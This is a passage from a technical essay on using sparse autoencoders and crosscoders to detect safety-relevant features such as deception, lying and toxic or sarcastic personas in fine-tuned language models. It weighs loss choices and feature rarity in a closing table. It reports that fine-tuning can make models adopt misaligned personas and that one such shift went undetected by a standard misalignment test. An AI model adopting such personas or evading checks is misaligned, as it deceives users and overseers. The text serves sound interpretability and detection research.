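where $C$ is the average of $h^+ + h^-$ over all atoms. (This $C$ is unrelated to the rare, moderate feature.) The constant prevents an atom with hardly any activity from getting an extreme score. But if an atom fires only on rejected responses and has 1% of the average total activation, its score is about −0.01. An atom with ten times the average activation and a mere 55–45 split gets 0.09. So a rare safety feature could have a perfectly good atom and still not make the shortlist.

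Diffing with an existing SAE is also limited to showing changes in atoms that the SAE already has. For example, in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) trained their SAEs on the original models, then found atoms for villains and gaslighting that became more active after fine-tuning. Three of the four atoms that Vetter and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B also appeared in this earlier work, but both studies used the same SAEs, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the dictionary was complete.

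Wang and colleagues suggest that longer fine-tuning may require crosscoders, and Vetter and colleagues suggest using them to find new features. A crosscoder can learn one dictionary for both versions of a model, including atoms for features that only the fine-tuned version uses. However, if its loss adds the two versions' squared errors, it still favours features the two versions share.

Suppose a feature of size $a$ fires at rate $p$ in both versions, and fine-tuning adds a new feature of size $b$ that fires at the same rate. An atom for the shared feature reduces the loss by $2pa^2$, while an atom for the new one reduces it by $pb^2$. With $a = 10$ and $b = 1$, the atom for the shared feature reduces the loss 200 times as much. The crosscoder could reconstruct both versions very well and still leave out the new feature, which is the difference the researcher was looking for.

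Using the unsquared norm for each version would lower the ratio to 20 if everything else were reconstructed perfectly. With a background residual of length 50, the ratio would return to about 200. A positive tilt would make the ratio even larger than it is under squared error. So for small changes made by fine-tuning, giving extra weight to large errors is the wrong approach.

Training an SAE on the difference between the two versions' activations on the same token would help more in this example. The shared feature would cancel out, so it would no longer compete for atoms. The new feature would still compete with every other change, many of which may be unrelated to safety.

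### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still useful despite their poor results on detection and steering, because both tasks start from a known concept. SAEs have an advantage when the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Someone reading the SAE atoms that changed most might discover that a model has started to imitate a sarcastic adviser, which a probe for deception can't reveal.

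The persona research supports this view. Wang and colleagues also ranked atoms by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, without prompts designed to reveal misalignment, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm atoms were still among the top 100. When they mixed bad examples into good training data, the toxic persona atom became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the model still scored 0% on the standard misalignment test.

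*Scaling Monosemanticity* also compared its atoms with directions computed from very few labelled examples. For each concept, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions from the text that activated them most strongly, and most of them did not steer the model as intended. A probe's advantage may therefore depend on having enough good labels.

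Wang and colleagues point out limits to these successes: they already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could easily detect it, and they were comparing models before and after brief fine-tuning. A persona that changes answers to a wide range of questions is probably one of the easier things to find, and a model that behaves badly only in rare circumstances would be a harder test.

The choice of loss arguably matters more for discovery than for detection, because researchers can train a probe for a known concept that an SAE misses, but wouldn't know to train one for an unknown concept. But they can't choose a loss to suit the size and frequency of a feature they haven't imagined. Training several dictionaries with different losses and texts, and searching their residuals, is safer than assuming the feature will be one kind of outlier.

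### The four cases

In the table below, a feature is rare if it fires on less than 1% of tokens and large if it is longer than the usual residual. "No evidence" means none of the measurements above place a safety-relevant feature in that category.

| Feature | What helps it get an atom | Safety atoms with that firing rate | Safety atoms with that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and large | Squared error, or a positive tilt for even more emphasis | Deception (0.135%) and lying (0.54%) | No evidence |
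| Rare and small | More text about the concept or a wider dictionary; changing the norm does little | The same two atoms, since their size is unknown | No evidence |
| Common and large | Almost any loss, except a redescending one that treats its tokens as outliers | No evidence | No evidence |
| Common and small | An unsquared or capped loss, if rare large features are taking the atoms | No evidence; an atom for explanatory text may belong here | No evidence |
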